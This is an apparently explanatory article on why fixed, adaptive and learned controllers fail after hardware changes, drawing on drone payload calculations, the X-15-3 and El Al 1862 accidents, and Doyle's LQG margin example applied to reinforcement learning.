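# Learned Controllers on Altered Hardware: Why They Fail and How They Might Report Their Own Limits

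## Controllers, parameters and operating limits

A controller is a program or device that reads a machine's sensors, compares what the machine is doing with what it should be doing, and sends commands to the motors, brakes or control surfaces. Drones, airliners, ships and walking robots depend on controllers. Engineers design or train a controller for a machine of a certain weight, shape and strength, and they usually finish before the machine enters service. The machine later changes when its owner adds cargo, a mechanic fits a different propeller, or a collision bends a wing. The controller still issues commands suited to the old machine, and the operator still follows limits that may no longer hold. In *Enabling Military Systems to Adapt to the Unexpected* (2021), DARPA, the US military's research agency, asked for machines that can "figure out what is still feasible" and alert the operator.

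Even a small hardware change can matter. Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) observe in *RAPTOR* that engineers often have to retune the conventional controllers of a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, after fitting a new type of propeller or battery. Neural-network controllers usually need new measurements of the drone and full retraining.

### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the physical machine the plant. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2006) describes control as a loop in which sensors measure the plant, the controller computes a correction, actuators apply it, and the sensors measure the result. The state of the plant is the set of variables sufficient to predict its future motion. For a drone, these are mainly position, velocity, tilt and rate of rotation. A command is the value the controller sends to an actuator, such as a motor speed.

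The simplest useful rule is proportional control, *u* = *ke*, where *e* is the error (desired value minus measured value), *u* is the command and *k* is the gain, which sets how strongly the controller reacts. The rule does not depend on what caused the error. But if the plant needs a steady push to stay where it is, some error must remain to produce that push. Integral control removes the leftover error by adding up past errors and correcting for the sum.

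Feedback can also make the controlled machine unstable. A correction that is too strong or arrives too late pushes the machine past its target, the next one pushes it back too far, and the swings grow. The stability margin is how far the loop's gain or delay can change before the machine becomes unstable.

Every actuator, such as a motor or control surface, has a limit of force, position or speed. At that limit the actuator is saturated, and a larger command has no further effect. When a machine's oscillations are growing, saturation often stops the growth and leaves a limit cycle, which is a self-sustaining oscillation. Åström and Murray show how easily oscillation arises under on-off control, the rule in a basic thermostat. The actuator is always at one extreme or the other, so a tiny error flips it across its full range, and the temperature swings around the target.

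Saturation can be hard for an operator to diagnose. In the support forum thread *I'm missing something about "hold" mode*, dcg, a user of the PX4 drone autopilot, reported that the speed error kept growing while the commanded tilt stayed at zero, and suspected the logic of the hold mode. A reply based on the flight log attributed the problem to thrust, which was at its maximum throughout. When a drone at maximum thrust cannot hold its height, the autopilot overrides the roll and pitch commands and levels the drone to save altitude. This protection is sensible, but the user needed a log file and outside help to learn that the drone had reached a limit.

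### Two ways for a model to be wrong

Most controllers are based on a model, a set of equations for how the plant responds to commands. Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the value of a quantity in those equations, such as mass, friction or motor strength. Unmodelled dynamics are behaviour of the plant that the equations leave out, such as a flexing wing or a delay. A payload can introduce either. A payload bolted to a drone's frame changes the mass and a few related parameters. A payload hung from a rope also swings, and the original equations can't represent that motion whatever value is used for the mass.

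Feedback control often works well even when parameters are uncertain. Åström and Murray simulated a cruise control, tuned for a 1,600 kg car at 25 m/s, on a 3-degree hill. They varied the mass up to 2,000 kg, the speed from 10 to 40 m/s, and the gear ratio, but kept the controller settings unchanged. The largest speed error ranged from 0.2 to 0.6 m/s, and the car recovered in about 15 seconds. In some cases the command slightly exceeded full throttle. The simulation did not cap the throttle, so those cases would need a fuller model.

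Unmodelled dynamics are harder to spot. In another of the textbook's examples, two plants are identical except that one has two extra lags of 0.025 seconds each. Without a controller, both respond to a sudden command in almost the same way. Under the same feedback, the plant with the extra lags oscillates ever more widely, while the other settles. A mechanic who tests an altered machine with its controller switched off could therefore miss an alteration that will make the machine unstable when the controller is on.

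A running system can look for both kinds of error by checking the residual, the difference between what the model predicted and what the sensors measured. A persistent residual is a sign that something does not fit the model. Identifying it takes further work, and determining what the machine can still do takes even more.

### Robust, adaptive and learned controllers

A robust controller is a fixed controller designed to work for every plant in a stated set. The designer might specify that the load weighs between 0 and 0.5 kg and look for one rule that keeps the plant stable across that range. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a review of the field, that a rule designed for the worst case is cautious in every case and usually performs poorly. The guarantee also covers only plants in the set.

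An adaptive controller changes its own settings during operation, based on its measurements. It might estimate the drone's mass from its response to thrust, then raise its thrust commands to match. This avoids some of the caution, but according to Brunke and colleagues, the designer has to know the form of the uncertainty in advance, for example that a single unknown number enters the equations at a known place. The estimates also don't always converge on the true values.

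A learned controller, or policy, is trained to turn measurements into commands, and is usually a neural network. The most common training method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for good behaviour over many trials, often in simulation. This can produce skilled control without an explicit model, but generally with few formal guarantees.

The categories overlap. Domain randomization trains a policy in simulation on many plants with randomly drawn parameters. A policy trained this way without memory resembles a robust controller, and Eschmann and colleagues argue that it becomes conservative for the same reason. Their own policy has a memory of recent measurements and commands. Its network weights stay fixed in flight, but its behaviour adjusts to the drone it is flying, so it is adaptive in effect.

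### Two kinds of envelope

A controller's design envelope is the range of conditions and configurations it was designed or trained for. In *MAVEN* (2026), for example, a learned quadrotor policy was trained on thrust losses of up to 50%. The experimenters then fitted a smaller propeller that reduced thrust by about 70% at a typical hover setting, which put the drone outside the policy's design envelope.

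The safe operating envelope consists of the states from which some available sequence of commands can keep the machine, as it now is, within its safety limits. These are only some of the states within the limits. *A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (2014) gives the example of a drone with a maximum tilt of 45 degrees, a maximum speed of 5 m/s and a permitted height of 1 to 7 metres. A drone 1.1 metres up and diving at 5 m/s is within all these limits, but it will drop below the minimum height almost at once whatever the controller does. The calculation therefore searches for starting states from which the drone can stay within all the limits for the next two seconds.

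Aircraft engineers often use a related definition based on the reachable set, which is all the states a machine can reach within a given time using its available commands. *Probabilistic Flight Envelope Estimation with Application to Unstable Overactuated Aircraft* (2020) defines the safe flight envelope as the states that an aircraft can reach from steady flight within a set time and from which it can return to steady flight within the same time.

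An alteration can move a machine out of its design envelope without shrinking its safe operating envelope. Eschmann and colleagues trained their policy on drones whose maximum thrust was at most 5 times their weight, then ran it on a more capable simulated drone with a ratio of about 12. The policy kept the drone stable and followed fast trajectories, but with a substantial height error. Tracking became excellent once they capped the ratio at 5.

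### A drone with a payload

An example drone has a mass of 1.0 kg and a maximum thrust of 20 N. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) gives the standard equation for such a drone's acceleration, which is the thrust divided by the mass, in the direction the rotors push, minus gravity, plus any disturbance such as wind. The thrust must lie between a minimum and a maximum.

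To move sideways the drone banks, so that part of its thrust points sideways. The upward part must still equal the weight if the drone is to hold its height. At full thrust, that condition fixes the steepest possible bank:

cos(bank angle) = weight / maximum thrust

The weight is 9.8 N, the ratio is 0.49, and the angle is about 61 degrees. The sideways acceleration is gravity times the tangent of the angle, or about 17.4 m/s². With 0.6 kg of payload, the weight rises to 15.7 N, the angle falls to about 38 degrees, and the sideways acceleration falls to about 7.7 m/s². The payload adds 60% to the mass and cuts the sideways acceleration by more than half, because the heavier drone uses more of its thrust to stay up and has more mass to accelerate with the rest.

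| Total mass | Thrust needed to hover | Steepest bank at constant height | Sideways acceleration at that bank | Height lost in stopping a 5 m/s descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 kg | 9.8 N (49% of maximum) | 61° | 17.4 m/s² | 1.2 m |
| 1.6 kg | 15.7 N (78%) | 38° | 7.7 m/s² | 4.6 m |
| 2.0 kg | 19.6 N (98%) | 11° | 1.9 m/s² | 66 m |
| 2.1 kg | 20.6 N (103%) | none | none | cannot stop |

The last column assumes that the drone is level and reaches full thrust instantly. At 2.0 kg the drone hovers and would look normal to an operator, but it can barely steer and needs 66 metres to stop a moderate descent. At 2.1 kg it cannot hover.

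Real limits are tighter than these, because the rotors' thrust cannot change direction instantly. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions* gives the time needed to turn the thrust through a large angle as a fixed lag plus a delay that grows with the angle and shrinks with the maximum rate of rotation. If a drone can roll at 200 degrees per second, levelling out from a 60-degree bank takes at least 0.3 seconds, during which a drone sinking at 5 m/s loses more than a metre. Whether a drone can still avoid the ground can therefore depend on its tilt as well as its position and velocity.

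### Three questions about an altered machine

When the loaded drone flies badly, there are three different things to ask.

A controller can fail because it is badly tuned for the new machine. Suppose a drone's controller always supplies the 9.8 N of thrust the drone needs when empty, plus 20 N for each metre of height error. When loaded to 1.6 kg, the drone needs another 5.9 N, so it settles about 29 cm too low. The motors still have 4.3 N in reserve, so the fault is in the controller's settings, and integral control or a better estimate of the mass would correct it.

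Flying the same altered hardware with different controllers can isolate this kind of fault. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a quadrotor with up to 25% added mass. Under a fixed learned policy, the quadrotor sagged because the policy commanded too little thrust, while adaptive versions held position with a typical error of about 3 cm or less. *Adapting Neural Robot Dynamics on the Fly for Predictive Control* (2026) tested a drone carrying an extra 350 g, or 35% of its mass. Updating the model in flight improved position tracking by 21% on a figure-eight course and 26% on a circle. Both conditions used the same motors, so at least that much of the error came from the model.

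Such comparisons are fair only if both controllers are well tuned. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2025) warns that a conventional controller may lose to a learned one simply because nobody tuned it properly.

**Have the safe limits shrunk?** In the earlier example, the drone must stay at least 1 metre above the ground and fly no faster than 5 m/s. When empty, it can descend at full speed to about 2.2 metres and still stop in time. With 0.6 kg on board, it must start braking at 5.6 metres. Even a perfectly tuned controller does not change that figure, and an operator who brakes at the old height will break the 1-metre limit. Someone has to calculate the new braking height and pass it on to the operator.

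Eschmann and colleagues hung water bottles from a larger quadrotor and flew it outdoors. Their policy could still hover with a 1.2 kg payload, which brought the take-off weight to 2.4 kg, and could follow trajectories with 600 g. These flights show that both tasks were possible, but not where the safe operating envelope ends. The drone's thrust was roughly 3.2 times its weight. If that figure is for the unloaded drone, doubling the mass would reduce the ratio to 1.6, enough to hold height at a bank of about 51 degrees. Finding the limit of the envelope requires a calculation like this, which is only as accurate as its model of the altered machine.

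A task or limit is infeasible if no available command can satisfy it, whatever the controller. The example drone cannot hover at 2.1 kg, nor can it hold height in a 50-degree bank at 1.6 kg, which would take 24 N of thrust. When empty, it can hold height in the same bank with 15 N. If a task is infeasible, the operator has to drop the load or change the task, for instance by banking less, because further adaptation can only saturate the motors.

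A single success shows that a task is feasible, but a failure doesn't show that it is infeasible, because another controller might have succeeded. Showing infeasibility requires ruling out every possible command, which a comparison of weight with maximum thrust can do. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) illustrates the difference with a payload test that raises the upper limit on added mass from zero to 200% of the vehicle's own mass, in steps of 50%. A non-adaptive controller got much worse as the load grew, while two adaptive ones kept high success rates. Carrying the 200% load requires a maximum thrust of more than three times the drone's own weight. The example drone's maximum thrust is only about twice its weight, so with a 150% load it would stay on the ground under any of the three controllers.

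Accident investigations reconstruct what happened to real machines and crews outside their limits, but nobody can rerun the accident with a different controller. Theoretical results can cover every plant that meets their assumptions, but they leave open whether a particular damaged machine does. Flight tests include the real air, structure and delays that simulations simplify, but usually consist of a small number of flights with a safety pilot ready to take over. Simulator studies can measure whether pilots fly better when a display shows the new limits, provided the displayed limits are correct. Field trials combine detection, control and operator in one machine, which makes it hard to tell which part produced a good result.

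## Accident investigations: two aircraft that left their design limits

Two crashes have become test cases for engineers who design controllers for damaged aircraft. On 15 November 1967 the X-15-3, a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force used for research, went out of control near the edge of space and broke up on the way down. On 4 October 1992 El Al flight 1862, a Boeing 747 freighter, lost both engines on its right wing after leaving Amsterdam and crashed while trying to return. Neither aircraft had a learned controller. Engineers had written the rules of the X-15-3's adaptive controller by hand, and the 747's crew flew it through conventional controls. The accidents are still relevant to learned controllers because in both cases a fault took the aircraft outside the conditions its designers had planned for, and the pilots did not find out how far outside those conditions they were.

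### How the MH-96 adjusted its gain

A B-52 bomber carried the X-15 to about 45,000 feet (13.7 km) and released it. The X-15 then climbed under rocket power and coasted to heights with almost no air. Because control surfaces work by deflecting air, a tail movement that turns the aircraft sharply in dense air does almost nothing at the top of the climb. No single gain suits both conditions. The pilot selected the gains on the first two X-15s, while the X-15-3 had a Honeywell system, the MH-96, that changed them automatically.

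NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) describes how the MH-96 adjusted its gain. The MH-96 compared the aircraft's measured rate of rotation with the output of a simple model of the response the designers wanted. It multiplied the difference by the gain and sent the result to the control surfaces. A higher gain made the aircraft follow the model more closely, up to a critical value at which the loop began to oscillate. To find this value, the MH-96 raised the gain until a small oscillation appeared, and lowered it whenever the oscillation exceeded a preset size. In thin air the surfaces had less effect, so the gain could go higher before an oscillation appeared. The system could adjust for this without measuring airspeed or air pressure.

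Dydek (2007), in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System*, an MIT master's thesis, reduced the rule to one signal:

*y* = |filtered command| − threshold

The filter passes only the frequencies at which instability is likely to appear. A positive *y* lowers the gain and a negative *y* raises it. Dydek's version also sets fixed upper and lower bounds on the gain and lets it fall faster than it rises.

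The MH-96 worked well on altered hardware. Over its 65 flights, mechanics added and removed wing-tip pods, fitted a distorted tail panel from another aircraft, and coated one panel until it was an inch (2.5 cm) thicker than its counterpart. According to NASA, none of these changes affected the handling. In simulator tests, pilots could still fly the aircraft with the MH-96 after engineers had changed its stability so much that nobody could control it without the system.

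The same smooth compensation left pilots with less information. They generally did not notice when an electronic component failed in flight. They also did not feel the changes in balance that normally occur when the landing gear or flaps move, and some were uneasy about losing those cues.

The gain also depended on a single signal, which could be wrong in either direction. Electrical noise, turbulence and brisk use of the stick all put energy into the frequency band that the filter passed. The gain then dropped as if the loop were oscillating, and the aircraft lost damping when it might need it most. A very large command saturated the electronics and masked the real oscillation, so the gain rose past its critical value. The oscillation then grew into a limit cycle, with the actuators moving at their maximum rate. NASA recorded two flights on which the X-15-3 briefly became uncontrollable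 in roll. The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, and pitch control was using all their available movement.

### The last flight of the X-15-3

On its last flight, piloted by Major Michael Adams, the X-15-3 carried a motor-driven probe in its right wing-tip pod. Nobody had operated the probe on a high-altitude flight, and managers had not required environmental tests of it because they did not class it as critical to flight. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr, 2014) gives a second-by-second account of what followed.

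| Time after launch (min:s) | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:00 | At about 90,000 feet (27 km) the probe's motor starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system. Data sent to the ground become erratic. |
| 1:21 | Adams reports warning lights for the flight-data computer and the instruments. |
| 1:33 to 1:53 | Adams rocks the wings for an experiment and exceeds the planned bank angles. The nose begins to drift to the right. |
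| 2:21 | Adams reports that the pitch and roll dampers, which resist unwanted rotation, have disengaged. |
| 2:58 | Adams takes direct control of the small steering rockets with the left-hand stick. |
| 3:32 | Adams reports that the controls feel "squirrelly". |
| 3:46 | The arcing stops. |
| 3:54 | Adams reports a spin. |
| 4:23 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted 45-degree dive. |
| 4:30 | The MH-96 enters a limit cycle and drives the control surfaces from one extreme to the other at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. |
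| 4:47 | The aircraft begins to break up. |

*The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) puts the loss of control at 230,000 feet (70 km) and nearly Mach 5. Adams, the aircraft's own stability, or both then ended the spin. The limit cycle started seven seconds later, 44 seconds after the arcing had stopped. Electrical noise can therefore explain the poor control during the climb and the coast, but the final oscillation needs a further cause.

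Adams was also using a misleading display. The main attitude instrument had two modes, and he had selected the one pilots seldom used. Barshi and colleagues find signs that when he took the left-hand stick, he responded as though the instrument were in its normal mode. He did not correct the heading error. He also forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he changed sticks. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

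People on the ground had plenty of evidence of trouble. The incoming data had been erratic since the first minute, and the altitude and speed readings disagreed with the radar. During the wing-rocking manoeuvre, one member of the ground team told the flight controller that the actuator movements were unusually large and that the pilot had a control problem. Adams had also reported the warning lights and the lost dampers. The flight controller kept telling Adams that he was on track and on heading, and 36 seconds before Adams reported a spin, told him that he was in "real good shape". Two seconds after Adams reported the spin, the controller asked him to bring in an experiment and switch on a camera.

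Radar shows only an aircraft's path, which partly explains this reassurance. Where there is almost no air, an aircraft can stay on its planned path while its nose points somewhere else. The accident board recommended giving the control room a heading indicator fed by data from the aircraft, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the immediate cause was the combined failure of the aircraft's design and ground control to alert the pilot to possible control problems and wrong data. They think the pilot was very likely unable to recognise the control problems himself, and that the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission when the signs were clear.

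An earlier flight plan suggests that the planned responses to such faults did not favour aborting after launch. An aviation-history website has transcribed an *X-15 Flight Request* for a flight by Adams scheduled for two weeks before the accident, with many of the same experiments. A fault in the inertial platform, which supplied attitude and velocity, was a reason not to launch. If the inertial system failed after launch, the pilot was to proceed as planned with a different display setting. If a damper failed after engine shutdown, he was to re-enter at a fixed angle of attack. The plan listed each fault separately, but Adams had several at once.

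### The dispute over adaptation

*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system lost its crew. Engineers have argued since the accident about how much adaptation was to blame. NASA's short public account, *X-15 Ship #3 Launched over Delamar Lake, NV*, attributes the oscillation to the Honeywell adaptive system.

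Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky simulated the accident in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008). They combined a model of the aircraft with a reconstruction of the MH-96 and replaced the pilot with a simple automatic controller. Eighty seconds into the flight, they cut the effectiveness of the right-hand tail surface by 80% to represent the electrical disturbance. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off heading, left its planned path near the top of the climb and went into a spin, and the adaptive system developed a limit cycle.

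Dydek and colleagues then simulated the same failure with a modern adaptive controller. It starts from a conventional controller tuned at ten points along the planned flight and adds a correction that changes in flight. It also calculates how much of the error comes from saturation and excludes that part from adaptation. The simulated aircraft completed its flight, although the weakened surface had only as much effect as a healthy one moving 6 degrees either way, instead of 30. The researchers concluded in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010) that with such a controller, all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have ended safely.

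This conclusion is much stronger than the simulation supports. The 80% loss is an assumption, chosen because it produces a similar sequence of events. The timeline by Barshi and colleagues includes electrical noise, disengaged dampers and a confusing display, but no sudden weakening of one tail surface. The modern controller's equations also allow for exactly this kind of fault, because they multiply the effect of each surface by a single unknown factor. The simulation did not reproduce some parts of the accident. The simulated wing-rocking manoeuvre stayed within its limits and the aircraft never came out of the spin, whereas in the real flight Adams recovered from the spin and the limit cycle began afterwards.

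Jeb Orr was technical lead of NASA's 2014 reassessment, according to the ACGSC, a committee of aerospace control engineers. In 2017 he argued in the *Journal of Aircraft* that adaptation was not a cause. He blamed filters in the control loop whose design ignored rate saturation. An actuator moving at its maximum rate falls behind its commands, and a filter can add more delay. If the combined delay exceeds the loop's stability margin, the aircraft oscillates, which can also happen with a fixed-gain controller.

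NASA's 1971 account gives some support to both explanations. Shortly before the first flight, engineers added a deep notch filter, which blocks a narrow band of frequencies, to stop the controller from shaking the tail at its natural frequency. The filter's delay produced limit cycles, so the engineers compromised on a weaker filter and a lower range of gains. This fits Orr's diagnosis, but the same account attributes the instability in flight partly to the gain changer, which let the gain climb past its critical value while saturation masked the oscillation. On that explanation, adaptation and saturation both contributed to the instability. The finding by Barshi and colleagues that the MH-96 induced the fatal oscillation is consistent with either explanation, because the MH-96 included both the filters and the gain changer.

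The 2008 simulation can't settle the question either. Dydek's thesis, which describes the model in more detail, leaves out the notch filter because the simulated aircraft is perfectly rigid. The thesis limits how far the control surfaces can move but gives no limit on how fast. The model therefore lacks both factors in Orr's explanation. A more direct test would start from the aircraft's state just after the spin, include the filters and rate limits, and hold the gain at a moderate value. If the oscillation still grew, adaptation would not have been necessary for it.

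If the gain changer was at fault, the remedy is an adaptive rule with a proof of stability. If the filters were at fault, any controller that commands faster movement than its actuators can deliver is at risk, whether it is fixed, adaptive or learned.

### El Al flight 1862

Metal fatigue and overload broke the joint between the right inboard engine's mounting and the wing. *A Benchmark for Fault Tolerant Flight Control Evaluation* (Smaili, Breeman and colleagues, 2013) reports that the engine knocked off the outboard engine beside it as it came away, and that the front of the wing ruptured as far back as the forward spar, one of the wing's main beams. The accident also disabled part of the hydraulic system. The crew lost the outboard ailerons and six of the ten spoilers, which are panels on top of the wing that help to roll the aircraft.

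The crew knew that the two right engines were giving no thrust, but not that they had come off the wing. Maciejowski and Jones, in *MPC Fault-Tolerant Flight Control Case Study* (2003), point to two consequences. The crew thought the engines were probably on fire and that they had to land as soon as possible, which may have led to hasty decisions. They also did not consider that the wing might now fly differently.

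The damage had reduced the aircraft's safe operating envelope. The two left engines pushed the nose to the right, and the torn right wing produced less lift and more drag than the left one. The crew had to oppose this with the rudder and ailerons. These surfaces lose force quickly as an aircraft slows down, while the engines keep pushing, so below some minimum speed the pilot can no longer hold the aircraft straight. The damage had changed that speed, and nobody on board knew the new minimum. The flight recorder shows that at about 260 knots the crew were using full rudder pedal, 60 to 70% of the control wheel's travel and high thrust on the remaining engines, which left them almost no control in reserve. They flew several right-hand circuits to lose height and lost control during their second attempt to line up with the runway. The aircraft hit an apartment building 13 km east of the airport.

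The Netherlands Accident Investigation Bureau and others who investigated the crash concluded that a successful landing had been highly improbable. They did not know the true extent of the damage to the wing. In 1997 Delft University of Technology and the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR reanalysed the flight and concluded that the aircraft was recoverable if the crew used control strategies outside their training.

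Weight was important to that second verdict. In the reconstruction reported by Smaili and colleagues, a 317-tonne aircraft in this condition needed more than its engines' maximum continuous thrust to stay level at 260 knots, though less than take-off thrust. At 262 tonnes it had a much larger thrust margin. By dumping more fuel, the crew could have reached a weight at which the model predicts enough control for a shallow approach at 200 to 210 knots. But dumping fuel takes time, and a crew that suspects an engine fire has good reason to land quickly. Not knowing what had happened to the engines may therefore have kept the crew from taking the option that would have helped most.

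Delft's model is a reconstruction from poor data. Smaili, Breeman and colleagues report in *Intelligent Flight Control Systems Evaluation for Loss-of-Control Recovery and Prevention* (2017) that the recorder's tape had broken in four places and held one sample per second. The analysts filled the gaps by interpolation, applied the crew's recorded control movements to a simulated 747, and compared its motion with the recording. They estimated the wing damage partly from a similar accident in 1993, when another 747 freighter lost one engine. That crew landed safely, using up to full rudder and more than the rated thrust on one engine. The landing shows that a crew can save a badly damaged 747, but flight 1862 had lost two engines.

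### Replaying the flight with other controllers

Later researchers simulated flight 1862 with controllers that the real aircraft did not have. These studies range from assuming complete knowledge of the damage to assuming none.

Maciejowski and Jones used model predictive control. Ten times a second, their controller used a model of the aircraft to predict its motion over the next 1.2 seconds and chose the commands that kept the predicted motion closest to what an undamaged 747 would do. It treated the limits of each engine and control surface as fixed constraints. They wanted the pilot to be able to fly the damaged aircraft as if it were a normal one, and used a second predictive controller in place of the pilot.

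The replay began at 1,500 metres and 128 m/s (about 250 knots), close to the conditions shortly before the crew lost control. The simulated pilot flew left and right turns like those needed to reach the runway and descended to ground level. The wheel and pedals sat off centre, but they moved in the same patterns as on the healthy aircraft. One engine and one rudder reached their physical limits during the replay.

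The study assumed, but did not build, a fault-detection system that gave the controller a correct description of the damage. Maciejowski and Jones call identifying the effects of a fault the hardest part of the problem. They also tuned the controller at length for this one accident and made no claim that it would work for others. The aircraft had enough data on board to derive a model of its damaged state, but analysts did so years later, not in real time. The replay therefore supports only the claim that a computer with the right model could have kept this simulated aircraft under control.

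The crew did not know the extent of the damage, so Alwi, Edwards and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of a sliding mode fault-tolerant controller for the El Al incident*, designed a controller that used no fault detection or other information about the failure. Sliding-mode control defines a target relationship among the tracking errors and commands strong corrections whenever the aircraft departs from it. The controller always divided its commands equally among all the actuators, working or not. If an aileron failed, the error persisted and the commands to the working surfaces grew. In a real-time 747 simulator, experienced pilots using the controller could position the damaged aircraft for landing.

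The result weakens the argument that a controller must diagnose damage before handling it. However, the result holds only under the stability conditions that Alwi and colleagues worked out for the scheme, and only if the surviving surfaces are powerful enough to control the aircraft. Because the design does not estimate what has failed, it also provides no basis for giving the crew a new minimum speed or a warning to dump fuel.

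A European research group with 13 partners, which worked from 2004 to 2008, turned the reconstructed flight into RECOVER, a simulation benchmark on which different teams could test their controllers. After a fault and an initial recovery, a run can include a phase in which the controller measures how the damaged aircraft behaves. The aircraft must then fly straight and level, turn, intercept the two radio beams that lead to the runway, and make its final approach, during which a sudden sideways shift imitates wind shear.

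Six airline pilots, averaging about 15,000 flight hours each, flew the benchmark in a moving-base simulator at Delft. One of the systems they tested estimated the damaged aircraft's aerodynamics during the flight and redistributed control accordingly. Smaili and colleagues report that the pilots could bring the aircraft back for a survivable approach and landing, and that in most cases it felt conventional to fly once the controller had adjusted. The evidence is weakest for the landing. The benchmark formally ends at the runway threshold because nobody has a realistic model of how the damaged 747 would behave close to the ground. The developers expected that a pilot who reached the threshold with the aircraft stable could land it. The predictive-control replay also omitted the final flare, in which the pilot raises the nose to slow the descent before touchdown.

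The aircraft's conventional feel is good for handling but possibly bad for the pilot's judgement. A pilot who feels a normal aircraft may ask for a normal turn or approach speed when the controls are already near their limits. Maciejowski and Jones considered this danger but thought the controller was unlikely to hide the aircraft's condition completely. They suggested giving the pilot a measure of how unusually the controller was using its actuators. The X-15 pilots had already met a milder form of the problem when the MH-96 compensated for component failures without the pilots noticing.

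### What an accident investigation can establish

Investigators can most reliably establish the order of events and who had which information. Recordings and radio transcripts show that the X-15-3's ground team had signs of trouble almost three minutes before the spin. The crew of flight 1862 believed their engines were still attached, and that belief explains more about their choices than any property of the control system. A laboratory test of a controller would not reveal what information the ground team had or what the crew believed.

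Claims about what would have saved an aircraft are weaker because they depend on a model. Analysts can check the model against the recorded flight, but a different controller, a lighter aircraft or a slower approach can create conditions for which there is little or no recorded data. The predictive-control replay and RECOVER also both use the same Delft reconstruction of flight 1862. Their agreement shows that more than one method can fly that model, but it adds little evidence that the model represents the real wing accurately.

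Investigators can also rarely trace an accident to a single cause. Testing the probe properly, aborting early or disengaging the MH-96 might each have saved Adams, and the crash does not show which would have been the most reliable protection. It also does not establish a failure rate. The MH-96 had flown 64 times before the crash without the loss of an aircraft, and investigators seldom study uneventful flights as carefully.

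## Theory: why a fixed or trained controller can fail after a small change

The X-15-3 and the El Al 747 left their design envelopes because of serious faults. A much smaller change can also make a machine unstable, even under the best controller for the original machine. "Best" usually means that the controller scores highest on a performance measure for that one machine, and such a controller can still fail on a slightly different one.

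### An optimal controller with a 1% margin

Control engineers often score a controller by a quadratic cost, the long-run average of weighted squared errors plus weighted squared commands. If the machine is linear, meaning that doubling every input doubles the response, and the sensors measure its whole state, the controller that minimizes this cost is a fixed set of gains called the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Its stability margins are generous enough that, in the standard continuous-time case, the machine stays stable if an actuator loses up to half its strength or gains any amount.

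Few machines measure their whole state, so designers add a Kalman filter, which estimates the state by running a model of the plant alongside the real one and correcting the estimate with each measurement. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller applies LQR gains to these estimates and is also optimal for its plant. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that such controllers have no guaranteed stability margins.

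The proof is a plant with two states:

*x*₁′ = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *w*

*x*₂′ = *x*₂ + *mu* + *w*

*y* = *x*₁ + *v*

A prime marks a rate of change, *u* is the command, *w* is a random disturbance, *y* is the only measurement, and *v* is its noise. The disturbance is σ times as intense as the noise. The actuator's strength is *m*, which is 1 on the machine the designer knew. Without control, both states grow. The designer seeks to minimize the average of *q*(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² + *u*².

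The optimal command is −*f* times the sum of the two estimated states, where *f* = 2 + √(4 + *q*). The filter corrects each estimate by *d* times the difference between the measured and predicted *y*, where *d* = 2 + √(4 + σ). If *q* and σ are both 60, the gains *f* and *d* are both 10.

The filter's model assumes that *m* is 1. For any other value, Doyle derived two conditions that the machine must meet to be stable:

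*d* + *f* − 4 + 2(*m* − 1)*df* > 0

1 + (1 − *m*)*df* > 0

With both gains at 10, the first condition becomes 16 + 200(*m* − 1) > 0, so *m* must exceed 0.92. The second becomes 1 + 100(1 − *m*) > 0, so *m* must be below 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and the full stability test raises the lower limit to 0.93. The machine is unstable if the actuator is more than 1% stronger than the designer assumed, and if it is 2% stronger, the state doubles about every 16 units of time.

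| Weights *q* and σ | Gains *f* and *d* | Lowest stable *m* | Highest stable *m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | 4 | 0.92 | 1.06 |
| 60 | 10 | 0.93 | 1.01 |
| 9,996 | 102 | 0.990 | 1.0001 |

The upper limit is 1 + 1/(*df*), so it falls towards 1 as the gains rise. A designer raises *q* to demand more accuracy and σ to prepare for stronger disturbances. Here, raising them makes the controller more sensitive to errors, although Doyle noted that engineers had often used both as rough ways to make a controller less sensitive.

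The weakness comes from combining the filter with a high gain. The filter corrects its estimate as if any unpredicted motion came from the disturbance, which pushes both states equally. The extra force from a strong actuator pushes only *x*₂, so the correction is wrong. The gain *f* then turns a small error in the estimate into a large command.

The example shows that optimality does not guarantee any margin, so designers have to check each controller separately. As a remedy, Doyle suggested designing the filter for fictitious noise and accepting a less accurate estimate. Engineers developed this into loop transfer recovery. On this plant, designing the filter for a very large disturbance that enters only through the actuator restores most of the LQR margin.

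### The same weakness in a trained policy

Reinforcement learning also searches for the controller that scores best on the training plant. Venkataraman and Seiler tested whether it has the same problem in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They converted Doyle's plant to discrete time with 0.1-second steps, set both weights to 1,000, and searched for a policy with four parameters. They started the search from 30,000 random points and ran 100 improvement steps from each.

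The best policy's score was 8% worse than the optimal LQG controller's. It was stable for actuator strengths from 0.963 to 1.011, compared with 0.980 to 1.0007 for the optimal controller. It also tolerated almost no additional delay. The researchers calculated each policy's score exactly instead of estimating it from trials, as ordinary reinforcement learning does, so a shortage of data cannot explain the fragility. More training would have brought the policy closer to the optimal controller, which has an even smaller stability margin.

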